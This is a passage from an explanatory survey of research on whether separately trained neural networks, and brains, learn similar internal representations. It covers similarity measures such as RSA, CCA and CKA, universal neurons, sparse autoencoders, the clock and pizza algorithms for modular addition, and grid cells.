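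They later added an example in which two people have the same concept of Nebraska, except that one person knows how far it is from Guadalajara and the other has never heard of Guadalajara. The first person's space then has an axis that the second person's lacks, and nothing in the geometry determines how much this difference should count. If every difference in belief counts, hardly any two people share a concept.

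The problem is concrete in neural networks because two networks may have different numbers of hidden units, and the units in one need not match those in the other.

### Comparing distances instead of axes

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, proposed a way to compare two networks' hidden-state spaces without matching their axes. They present the same inputs to both networks and record the hidden states. In each network, they calculate the distance between every pair of hidden states, which gives m(m − 1)/2 distances for m inputs. The score is the correlation between the two lists of distances. Rotating, reflecting or shifting either space does not change the score, because the distances stay the same. Uniformly rescaling a space does not change it either, because multiplying all the distances by a constant does not affect the correlation.

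Suppose network A has two hidden units and represents red as (0, 0), orange as (3, 0) and blue as (3, 4). Networks B and C each have one hidden unit. Network B represents the three colours as 0, 3 and 9, and network C represents them as 0, 6 and 9.

| Pair | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Orange and blue | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Red and blue | 5 | 9 | 9 |

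The average distance is 4 in A and 6 in B, so the differences from the average are −1, 0 and 1 in A and −3, 0 and 3 in B. Multiplying the paired differences and adding the products gives 3 + 0 + 3 = 6. The correlation is this total divided by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares, 2 and 18. That square root is also 6, so the correlation is 1. For A and C, the same calculation gives 3/6 = 0.5, because C places orange closer to blue than to red.

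Two different shapes can get a perfect score. The colours form a right-angled triangle in A and lie on a straight line in B, and no rotation or change of scale turns one into the other. The correlation is still 1 because each distance in B is three times the distance in A, minus 6, and neither the multiplication nor the subtraction affects the correlation. The measure is therefore a looser standard of sameness than requiring the distances to be equal after rescaling.

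### Networks with different senses

Laakso and Cottrell tested the measure on networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple, which gave 196,251 distances between pairs of samples for each network. They encoded the samples in four ways, which they compared to the sensory systems of different species. Three encodings used the intensity of light at 12 wavelengths, with each intensity represented as a decimal, as eight binary digits, or as a bump of activity spread over five units. The fourth gave only the sample's serial number, as three decimal digits. The serial number still contained information about the colour, because the samples were numbered in colour order, starting with 115 reds and then 120 yellows.

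They trained five networks with three hidden units on each encoding. Networks with the same encoding but different random starts had correlations above 0.87. Across the three intensity encodings, the correlations were above 0.8. Networks trained on serial numbers correlated somewhat less with the others.

The inputs explain part of this agreement. Distances in the decimal and bump encodings had a correlation of nearly 1, so those networks received inputs with almost the same geometry. Distances in the binary encoding had a correlation of only about 0.6 with those in the other two, so the hidden layers agreed more than the inputs did. The serial numbers are the best test, because their distances were almost unrelated to those in the other encodings.

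In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell kept only the serial numbers and a version of the decimal encoding with all 61 measured wavelengths. They varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. Networks with one or two failed to learn the task. The rest gave these average correlations:

| Comparison | Light intensities | Serial numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers of networks with different numbers of hidden units | 0.934 | 0.934 |
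| Hidden layer and the network's own inputs | 0.232 | 0.333 |

The hidden layers were thus not copies of the inputs, and the number of hidden units made little difference to their geometry. Ten more networks with five hidden units and different random starts also agreed closely, with average correlations of 0.929 for the intensities and 0.944 for the serial numbers. This is much stronger evidence of convergence between training runs than the three NETtalk trees, because it covers more networks and measures their agreement.

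But the correlation between networks trained on intensities and networks trained on serial numbers was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell thought shorter training was the most likely reason. They still concluded that networks with different "sensory systems" can represent the world in similar ways, which has some support from the first experiment but very little from the second.

The shared colour labels also raise the scores. Suppose each of two networks represents all the samples of a colour as a single point, and the distances between the five points average 1, with a standard deviation of 0.3, but are unrelated across the networks. About a fifth of all pairs of samples have the same colour, so their distance is 0 in both networks. Including these pairs raises the correlation from 0 to about 0.69. A correlation of 0.8 between encodings could therefore be largely due to the labels. Calculating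 the correlation only for pairs with different colours would show whether the encodings had anything more in common.

### Similar states and similar meanings

Churchland called this work a decisive answer to the challenge. In *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999), Fodor and Lepore replied that he had explained how creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar brain states, but they had asked how people with different beliefs can have similar concepts. The axes of a network's activation space are units, and a position records how active each one is, whereas the axes of a semantic space are properties, such as hardness or weight, and a position records what someone believes about a thing.

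They argued that similarity of brain states does not guarantee similarity of meaning. Suppose that a pattern of activity across some neurons causes an animal to flee. If the same neurons were part of a larger brain, with the same connections among themselves, the pattern might have another function or none. Adding dimensions can also change a concept. Two people may agree on how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, while one of them also believes that rocks are more alive than turtles. They match on the first three dimensions, but it is doubtful that they have similar concepts of a rock.

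Fodor and Lepore also doubted that similarity could explain meaning. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is in a coma. Two landscapes may be very similar even though only one contains a tiger. The respect in which things are similar matters, and a single similarity score does not specify it.

Some of these objections concern Churchland's idea of fitting a smaller space inside a larger one, which Laakso and Cottrell's measure does not require. But their measure pairs hidden states by the input that produced them, so both networks must receive the same inputs. The causes of the hidden states therefore partly determine what is compared. Fodor and Lepore had already asked why, if causes fix the meaning of the axes, they should not also fix the meaning of every concept, without any appeal to positions in a space.

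The colour networks also avoided the problem of differing beliefs, because they learned only five categories from one set of samples. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Francisco Calvo Garzón raised this problem in 2003. He objected that two people know very different things about their grandmothers, so their patterns for "grandmother" should be far apart if everything they know counts. Laakso and Cottrell did show that hidden layers can be compared even if their axes don't match. Whether agreement between hidden layers amounts to a shared concept depends on whether Churchland was right that a concept's relations to other concepts determine its meaning.

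### Representational similarity analysis

Neuroscientists faced the matching problem in practice. A brain scan divides the brain into small volumes called voxels, and no one knows which voxel in one person corresponds to which voxel in another, or to which unit in a computer model. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) presents a method for relating brain activity, behaviour and computational models without knowing these correspondences.

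Researchers show the same stimuli to two systems and record a pattern of activity for each stimulus. For each system, they put the dissimilarities between all pairs of patterns in a table called a representational dissimilarity matrix. They then calculate the correlation between the two tables. This is essentially Laakso and Cottrell's procedure, with a choice of dissimilarity measures and types of correlation. *Representational geometry* explains that comparing activity patterns directly would require a mapping between the two systems' voxels or units, which is hard to establish and usually takes a separate set of data. The tables make this mapping unnecessary because their rows and columns stand for stimuli.

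Researchers have used the method to compare people with monkeys, and both with deep networks trained to recognise objects. The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte concluded from such work that these networks learn representations "highly similar" to those in inferior temporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects.

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) argue in *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* that a high score does not justify conclusions about the features or mechanisms behind the geometry. They built two systems that transform the same inputs in very different ways. In one, the similarity of two inputs is exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between them and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. In the other, it is the cosine of the angle between the inputs as seen from the origin, so only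 their directions matter.

The systems received animals and vehicles as points on a plane. With birds and bicycles, the two tables of similarities were highly correlated. With dogs and aeroplanes, the correlation was low, although neither system had changed. A simplified case with one point for each kind of object, and σ = 3, shows how this can happen:

| Pair | Distance | Similarity by distance | Similarity by direction |
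|---|---|---|---|
| Bird (1, 4) and bicycle (4, 1) | 4.24 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Dog (1, 1) and aeroplane (4, 4) | 4.24 | 0.37 | 1 |

Both systems separate birds from bicycles, which differ in direction as well as position. Only the system that uses distance separates dogs from aeroplanes, which lie in the same direction from the origin. An experimenter who tested only birds and bicycles would find a shared geometry and might wrongly infer that the systems used the same features.

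Features that vary together in the stimuli can give different systems the same geometry, which Dujmović and colleagues call a mimic effect. For example, if every animal in a set of pictures is furry and rounded and every vehicle is smooth and angular, a network that encodes texture and one that encodes shape may both place the animals together and the vehicles together. Pictures of hairless animals or rounded cars could reveal the difference. The researchers argue that the nested categories in commonly used picture sets make misleadingly high similarity scores likely. They also cite earlier findings that the correlation between human visual cortex and deep networks can range from zero to almost as high as the noise in the data allows, depending on the pictures.

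## Comparing the units and layers of deep networks, 2013–2025

Large image networks revived the question of convergence in the 2010s. One of the most influential was AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues trained in 2012 to sort photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories. It has five convolutional layers, which apply each detector across the whole image as the T-C network did, followed by three fully connected layers.

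The first layers of deep networks trained on photographs look much alike from one training run to the next. They usually contain detectors for edges at particular angles and for blobs of colour. These features are useful for almost any task with photographs, so their recurrence does not show whether deeper layers also converge.

### Single units and random directions

Researchers had often interpreted a hidden unit by finding the images that activate it most strongly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, applied this method to single units and to random directions, which are random weighted sums of all the units in a layer. In a network for handwritten digits, one unit responded most strongly to digits with a round stroke at the bottom, and one random direction to digits with a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, too, the images for a random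 direction seemed to have as much in common as those for a unit. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the space of hidden states and not in its individual units. If so, there is no reason to expect separate training runs to produce the same units, because a rotated set of axes would work equally well.

The evidence that random directions are as meaningful as single units was weak, because it relied on judging by eye the few images farthest along each direction. If a layer places each kind of digit in its own cluster, the images farthest along almost any direction will come from one or two clusters and therefore look alike. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites later evidence that single units match meaningful concepts more closely than random directions do.

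Szegedy and colleagues also found that separate networks make some of the same mistakes. They altered images of digits very slightly to fool a network with 200 units in each of its two hidden layers. A separately trained network with 100 units per layer misclassified 20.3% of the altered images, although it made no errors when the researchers added larger random noise. The networks therefore shared some weaknesses in how they mapped inputs to outputs, but this does not show that their hidden layers had learned similar representations.

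### Matching units across four networks

Sejnowski and Rosenberg had been unable to match NETtalk's individual units across training runs. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) tried to match units across four networks based on AlexNet, trained from different random starts. The networks' accuracy on new images was between 58.65% and 58.84%. For each layer, they recorded every unit's activity on the ImageNet validation images and calculated its correlation, which does not depend on the scale of a unit's activity, with every unit in the same layer of another network.

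Li and colleagues paired units across networks in two ways. Semi-matching pairs each unit in one network with the most highly correlated unit in the other, so several units can share a partner. One-to-one matching gives every unit a different partner and maximizes the total correlation across pairs. The two methods chose the same partner for most of the well-matched units. Where they differed, the one-to-one partner was often much less correlated. Li and colleagues suggested that networks may have different numbers of units for the same features. If one network has six units for faces and another has five, one-to-one matching must pair one face unit with an almost unrelated unit.

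Matches were common in the early layers and rare in the deeper ones:

| Convolutional layer | Units | Units with no match above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 75% |

In the first layer, the best correlations ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3. Some features therefore recurred almost exactly, while others seemed to be rare ones that only one of the two networks had learned. Replacing correlation with mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships, gave similar results.

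Even matching units could differ greatly in average activity. In the second layer, a unit for horizontal lines averaged 121.8 in one network, while similar units in two others averaged about 27.

A unit without a counterpart might still correspond to a combination of units. Li and colleagues therefore trained linear maps to predict each unit in one network from the units in the other, similar to the "stitching" layers other researchers had used to connect networks. A penalty pushed most weights towards zero, so each prediction relied on few units. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 units predicted a unit almost as well as all 256, with an error of about 0.39 compared with 0.37. Neither prediction was very good, since even the strongest penalty, which leaves a map with little ability to predict anything, raised the error only to about 0.51. First-layer predictions were better, using 4.7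 units on average with an error of 0.235.

In the deeper layers, the maps predicted poorly even without a penalty, and the researchers did not understand why. The maps may have been poorly fitted. In the fourth layer, the error was 0.478 with no penalty and 0.423 with a mild one, even though the map without a penalty could have used the same weights as the other. Better-fitted maps might have shown more agreement.

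Some features matched only as groups. When Li and colleagues grouped the units of two networks by correlated activity, they found four second-layer units in one network and three in the other that all responded to green objects. They concluded that separate networks share small subspaces (sets of directions within the hidden space) but not the units that span them. They described the early layers as a mixture of local codes, where single units recur, and slightly distributed codes, where a few units in one network correspond to a few in another. They did not report how well random directions or untrained networks would match, so we cannot tell from the correlations how much of the agreement came from the images alone.

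### Canonical correlation

Scores that compare whole layers do not require individual units to match. Three features, s, p and q, can show how these scores work. Each is 1 or −1 on each of four inputs, and no two are correlated.

| Input | s | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Network A has one unit for s and one for p, while network B has one for s and one for q. They therefore share one feature out of two.

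Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of A's units and a weighted sum of B's units that correlate as highly as possible. It then finds another pair, uncorrelated with the sums already found, and continues until one layer has no directions left. In the example, the best pair is s in both networks, with a correlation of 1. This leaves p and q, with a correlation of 0, so the mean correlation is 0.5. Applying an invertible linear map to either layer does not change the result, because weighted sums of the new units can reproduce every weighted sum of the old ones.

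The mean canonical correlation counts a direction with hardly any activity as much as a dominant one. In 2017, Maithra Raghu and colleagues introduced a variant called SVCCA, which first discards the directions with the least variation, typically keeping enough to account for 99% of the total variance. Invertible linear maps leave the SVCCA score unchanged only if this step keeps the same directions.

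Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, proposed another variant, projection-weighted CCA. They compared layers during training with the same layers at the end, and found that many of the canonical correlations kept changing after the network's performance had levelled off. They regarded those directions as noise, so they weighted each correlation by how much of the layer's activity its direction accounts for. The weights depend on the individual units, so even rotating the layer's activity can change the score.

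### Networks that generalise and networks that memorise

Morcos and colleagues used their score to compare networks that had learned real categories with networks that had memorised arbitrary labels. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories, and another five on the same images with a single shared set of shuffled labels. All ten networks reached almost zero training error.

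In the early layers, the networks were about equally similar whichever labels they had learned. In the later layers, networks trained on true labels were much more alike than those trained on shuffled labels, though the distances between them were still well above zero. Two networks that had memorised the same shuffled labels were as different from each other as from a network trained on true labels, so giving the same outputs in training was not enough to make the later layers agree.

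Morcos and colleagues also varied layer width from a quarter to seven times the usual number of units. Wider networks were more similar to one another and more accurate on new images, and the distance between networks correlated with their accuracy at −0.96. Width changed along with both similarity and accuracy, so this correlation does not show that similarity improves accuracy. Gröger and colleagues later showed that width can also inflate similarity scores, although Morcos and colleagues limited this problem by comparing 128 units from each network.

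The training procedure mattered too. Two hundred networks with the same architecture but different random starts and learning rates fell into five clusters by similarity, which corresponded to the learning rates. Many networks in different clusters had similar accuracy.

### Weak matches between groups of units

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, returned to the groups of units that Li and colleagues had found. They defined a match as a pair of groups, one from each network, in which every unit is close to a weighted sum of the units in the other group. To find the largest match, they start with all the units and repeatedly remove any that the other network's remaining units cannot reproduce within a set error, until none need removing. The score is the share of units left.

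They trained five networks for each combination of architecture and dataset, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In most convolutional layers the score was very low, and in deep networks it was almost zero. Layers near the output sometimes scored well, which they attributed to the fact that accurate networks must produce similar outputs. Even there, they found very few matches between small groups. They left open whether the networks had really learned different representations or the score was unsuitable.

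One reason to doubt the score is that it can change when the information in a network does not. In the example, networks A and B score 0.5 because their s units match and the other two units do not. Suppose A's units instead hold s + p and s − p, which is the same information after a rotation and a uniform change of size. Network B can't reproduce either unit unless the allowed error is very large, so the procedure removes both. B's units then have nothing to match, and the score falls to 0. *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations* (2019) also argued against the score.

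### Centred kernel alignment

To ignore only rotation and overall changes of size, Kornblith and colleagues proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA). To calculate its simplest form, linear CKA, one first subtracts each unit's average activity. For every unit in one network and every unit in the other, one then multiplies their activities on each input and adds up the products. If S(A, B) is the sum of the squares of these totals, then

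CKA(A, B) = S(A, B) / √(S(A, A) × S(B, B))

In the example, the two s units have a total of 4 and every other pair across the networks has a total of 0, so S(A, B) is 16. Within each network, each of the two units has a total of 4 with itself and 0 with the other, so S(A, A) and S(B, B) are both 16 + 16 = 32. CKA is 16/32 = 0.5. Like representational similarity analysis, linear CKA in effect compares two tables of similarities between inputs. The similarity of two inputs is calculated by multiplying each unit's activity on one input by its activity on the other, then adding the products.

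CKA can change if only some of a layer's units change in size. Suppose the s units become three times as active in both networks. The total for this pair rises to 36, and CKA becomes 1,296/1,312, or about 0.99. The table shows how rotating A or tripling s affects four scores:

| Score | Changes it ignores | A and B | A rotated | s tripled in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average best correlation for A's units | Order of units, size of each unit, shifts | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
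| Wang and colleagues' match | Order of units, size of each unit | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mean canonical correlation | Any invertible linear map, shifts | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, reflection, uniform rescaling, shifts | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.99 |

Kornblith and colleagues tested the scores on ten networks with the same architecture, trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. They reasoned that each layer in one network should be most similar to the corresponding layer in another. Linear CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 15.1% for the best version of SVCCA, 11.1% for projection-weighted CCA and 1.4% for mean canonical correlation. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time. On transformers, the type of network behind most language models, all the scores passed the test. The test shows that CKA can distinguish layers, but the best-matching layers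 may still not be very similar.

Trained networks had much higher CKA with each other than with untrained ones, so the architecture and images alone did not explain their similarity. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 were similar to networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has different categories, in their early layers but not in their later ones. In a layer of 64 units near the output, two networks trained on CIFAR-10 were similar mainly along about ten directions. Since CIFAR-10 has ten categories, much of this similarity may reflect the shared labels, as in Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks.

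Kornblith and colleagues argued that the directions with the most activity should count for more because they are consistent across networks and useful. But the next layer can amplify a weak signal with a large weight. In the example with s tripled, CKA is 0.99 even though half the features differ, and the outputs might depend on those features.

Some findings hold for more than one similarity measure. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) compared recurrent networks on three tasks, and both SVCCA and CKA grouped the networks by architecture.

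### Universal neurons in language models

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, repeated the search for matching units in language models. They used five versions of OpenAI's GPT-2 that had the same architecture and training data but started from different random weights. They recorded the activations of the hidden units, or neurons, on 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). For each neuron in one model, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other four.

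They also included a baseline that Li and colleagues had lacked. They randomly rotated the activity in each layer of the other models and found each neuron's highest correlation with the resulting directions. They called a neuron universal if its average best correlation with real neurons exceeded this baseline by more than 0.5. The test addresses the issue that Szegedy and colleagues had raised, because a neuron that matched random directions just as well would not qualify.

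Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in a medium-sized GPT-2, or about 1.3%, qualified as universal. The share was similar in Pythia-160M, a model from another family, and 4.16% in a small GPT-2. Universal neurons were usually easy to interpret. Some responded to a particular letter, to the token after a comma or to medical text. A universal neuron with a close match in one model generally had close matches in the others too.

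*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five models through training. Universal neurons appeared early, and over 80% of them remained universal at later stages. Removing them made the models' predictions significantly worse.

A few units therefore have a special role across training runs, contrary to what Szegedy and colleagues concluded. But models with a low percentage of matching units may still represent the same things, since one model's hidden space can be a rotation of another's even when no units match.

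### Sparse autoencoders and their random starts

Since most neurons respond to several unrelated things, researchers turned to features that do not line up with single neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to express each hidden state of another model as a sum of a few directions from a large collection:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Here h is the hidden state, b is a constant and each d is the direction of one feature. The z's measure how active the features are, and most are zero for any one input. Training reduces the approximation error while keeping few features active, either by penalizing activity or by allowing only the k most active features. Many researchers hoped that SAEs would reveal a model's true features.

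Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether an SAE's features depend on its random initialization. They trained SAEs on the same layer of the same model, using the same text in the same order. They matched the features one to one, first by input weights and then by output weights, and counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In Pythia-160M, two SAEs with about 32,000 features shared 42%. In Llama 3 8B, a larger model, SAEs with about 131,000 features shared 30%.

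Paulo and Belrose compared nine sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of Pythia-160M and found that about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the others. Many unshared features were still easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the feature matched to it in another SAE responded to letters inside longer words. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had reported that its SAEs were robust to the random start. Paulo and Belrose noted that earlier reports of high agreement came from smaller SAEs with a different activation function.

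The SAEs analysed identical hidden states, so this instability does not show that separately trained language models represent different things. When researchers use SAEs to compare two models, the features may fail to match because the models differ or because the SAEs do. If two SAEs of one model share only 42% of their features, a similar figure for two different models is no evidence that the models differ. Researchers therefore need to use the agreement between SAEs of a single model as a baseline.

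Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied the features that do not recur by training 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in another SAE about 75% of the time. Most features recurred in nearly every run, while a smaller group almost never did. Removing stable features damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were active less often and were more likely to respond to details such as punctuation and fragments of words.

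The unstable features differed between runs but together spanned similar subspaces. The SAEs had apparently divided a shared region along different axes, much as Li and colleagues had found for units in image networks. For example, suppose one SAE has three features at right angles and another has a feature pointing equally towards all three. That feature's cosine similarity with each of the three is only 0.58, so it counts as unmatched even though it lies within the space they span.

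The settings of an SAE can also greatly change how many of its features recur in other SAEs. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three SAEs at each of three settings on the same layer of a small Pythia model. With up to 64 features active at a time, about 64% of the features recurred in both of the other SAEs. The figure was 56% with 128 and only 3.4% with 256. With 256, most of the features were almost never active, but even among the active ones only about 16% recurred.

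Changing the training method can make SAEs agree more. *Aligned Training* (2026) ties the weights that detect each feature to the direction that represents it, and reports that SAEs trained from different random starts on a layer of Google's Gemma 2 model then learn more similar features. It also attributes the apparent stability of another type, archetypal SAEs, to giving the separate runs the same starting point.

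## Networks that perform alike but differ inside, 2017–2026

A network can reach zero training error without learning anything that applies to new cases. Zhang and colleagues showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) by giving each training image a random label. Standard networks learned the random labels perfectly, with no change to the training settings. As the researchers randomised a growing share of the labels in CIFAR-10, the error on new images rose towards 90%, the error rate of guessing among ten categories.

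*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this result was a puzzle. The networks fit both random and real labels, so they are not limited to fairly simple functions, and such a limit cannot explain why they generalise from real labels. Regularisation, such as weight decay, does not fully explain it either, because Zhang and colleagues found it neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation.

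*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) showed that the hidden layers of networks trained on random labels still picked up properties of the images. This could help the networks when they later trained on new images, but it could also hurt because the later layers had become too specialised. The result fits the finding by Morcos and colleagues that early layers were about equally similar across networks whether they had learned true or shuffled labels.

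### Equal test scores, different generalisation

A good score on new examples is better evidence of structure than a low training error, but networks can achieve either with very different solutions. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the random starting weights of the final classifier and the random batches of training examples.

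Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, the standard test. The researchers then tested the copies on sentence pairs in which the second sentence swaps the subject and object of the first. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

A network would score zero if it took the shortcut of answering "yes" whenever the second sentence contains only words from the first, because it would get every swapped pair wrong. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the less successful copies used something close to this shortcut, treating a sentence as an unordered collection of words, while the more successful ones used grammatical features. Juneja and colleagues later found that the two groups also lie in separate regions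 of weight space, with no low-error path between them.

Alexander D'Amour and colleagues made the general argument in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training task is underspecified if it allows many networks that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. They gave examples from image recognition, medical imaging and language processing. The four T-C detectors of 1985 are a small example, because they responded alike to the training letters but differently to a plus sign.

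These differences appear in the outputs under the right test. But networks trained on simple arithmetic can differ inside even when all their answers match.

### Two ways to add on a clock

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, where 8 + 6 = 2. Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 how a small transformer performed it, and researchers now call that method the clock algorithm. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), by Zhong and colleagues, showed that other networks learn a different method, and named it the pizza algorithm.

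Both methods place the numbers around a circle. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240° and 6 at 180°. Each number's coordinates are the cosine and sine of its angle, which gives (−0.5, −0.87) for 8 and (−1, 0) for 6.

As *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes it, the clock algorithm turns the inputs into rotations, adds the rotations, and then rotates back by each candidate answer. The addition uses two trigonometric identities:

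cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For 8 and 6, the results are 0.5 and 0.87, the coordinates of 60°, or 2 o'clock. The score for a candidate answer at angle C is cos(A + B − C), which is 1 for the correct answer, 0.87 for the hours on either side and −1 for the hour opposite.

The pizza algorithm averages the coordinates instead of multiplying them. The midpoint between 8 and 6 is (−0.75, −0.43), which lies at an angle of 210°, halfway between the angles of the two numbers. Doubling this angle gives 420°, which is the same as 60°.

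| Numbers | Sum of angles | Midpoint | Direction of midpoint | Direction doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 6 | 420°, or 60° | (−0.75, −0.43) | 210° | 60°, so the answer is 2 |
| 11 and 3 | 420°, or 60° | (0.43, 0.25) | 30° | 60°, so the answer is 2 |
| 1 and 7 | 240° | (0, 0) | None | No answer |

The midpoint of 8 and 6 lies on the opposite side of the centre from the midpoint of 11 and 3, but doubling either midpoint's angle gives the same answer. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, like a cut across a pizza.

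A network can approximate the doubling with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU units because |x| is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). If the midpoint is (x, y), then |x| − |y| and (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2 are roughly proportional to the cosine and sine of the doubled angle. For 8 and 6, these values are 0.32 and 0.61, which give an angle of about 63°, so the nearest hour is still 2.

The pizza algorithm fails for 1 and 7 because they lie opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. If the clock has an odd number of hours, such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are nearly so and have a midpoint close to the centre. A network can compensate by using several circles with the numbers in a different order on each, so that two numbers nearly opposite on one circle are usually not on another. Zhong and colleagues found that networks often ran several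 imperfect copies of the pizza algorithm in parallel.

Their networks switched sharply between the two algorithms as the researchers varied the networks' width and the strength of attention. Attention sets how much each token contributes to the calculation at another position. Because these contributions depend on the tokens, attention can supply the multiplications that the clock algorithm needs. Constant attention can only form a fixed weighted sum, which is enough to compute the midpoint.

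*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the two methods are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. Under the exact theorem, for example, a whole number from 0 to 11 can be identified from its remainders after division by 3 and by 4. If both remainders are 2, the number must be 2.

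Groups of hidden units play a similar role in pizza and clock networks. In one pizza network for addition modulo 59, a group of units favoured answers spaced about 59/15 = 3.93 apart. Other groups favoured answers with other spacings, and combining the groups gave the correct answer. A clock network combined its groups in the same way. After the researchers reordered the inputs to suit each unit's spacing, the pizza units also looked the same as the simpler kind of unit.

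This is good evidence that the networks combine partial answers in the same way, but they compute those partial answers differently. After the clock algorithm adds the angles, the pair 8 and 6 has the same coordinates as the pair 11 and 3. In the pizza algorithm, the midpoints of these two pairs are 1.37 apart. Whether the networks converge therefore depends on comparing their general plan or their hidden states at a particular step.

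### Do networks that track position develop grid cells?

Grid cells are neurons in rodent brains that fire when the animal is at any of many places arranged in a regular hexagonal pattern. In 2018, researchers reported that networks trained to track position from movement developed hidden units with similar patterns. This suggested that the task favours a hexagonal code, and that brains and artificial networks had converged on it.

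Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete disputed this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022). They trained networks with many designs and found that most learned to track position without developing hexagonal patterns. The patterns depended on particular choices, especially how the target outputs encoded position. Ben Sorscher and colleagues replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that their mathematical theory had already predicted which choices would produce the patterns.

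The reply defends the theory but concedes that training to track position is not enough by itself. The resemblance to rodents is therefore evidence about the brain only if there are independent reasons to think the brain meets the same conditions.

The review *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026) cites later work by Schaeffer and colleagues, who obtained groups of grid cells through self-supervised learning, in which the training signal comes from the data rather than from supplied answers. It also cites a paper that attributes position tracking in virtual agents to units other than the grid cells. If that paper is right, a network can contain grid cells that contribute little to tracking position.

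### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, by Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley, compares networks with nearly identical outputs. Each network draws one image by computing every pixel's colour from the pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre. Plotting a hidden unit's activity at every pixel gives a complete picture of how that unit responds.

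Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. Each user saw 15 images at a time and selected the ones they liked. An evolutionary algorithm then mutated and combined the networks that generated those images, sometimes adding units or connections. Over many generations, and without a fixed target, users arrived at pictures of a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

The researchers converted each of these three evolved networks into an ordinary layered network that performs the same computation. They then gave a copy of each layered network new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the same image. After 100,000 steps, the skull images from the evolved and trained networks looked the same.

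The two networks' hidden units differed. In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted. Separate units corresponded to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The trained network had irregular patterns throughout its 12 hidden layers, and the two sides of the image matched only at the output.

Kumar and colleagues called the trained network's representation fractured and entangled. It is fractured because separate mechanisms do the same job, and entangled because features that should be independent affect one another. They called the opposite a unified factored representation.

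A hidden unit in these networks can produce symmetry by computing 2e^(−x²) − 1, where x is the horizontal distance from the centre. Its activity is 0.56 at both x = 0.5 and x = −0.5. If later units receive only this value and the vertical coordinate, any change to their weights affects both sides equally. Another network could draw the left eye with one unit and the right eye with another. It might produce the same picture, but changing an outgoing weight of one of these units would alter only one eye.

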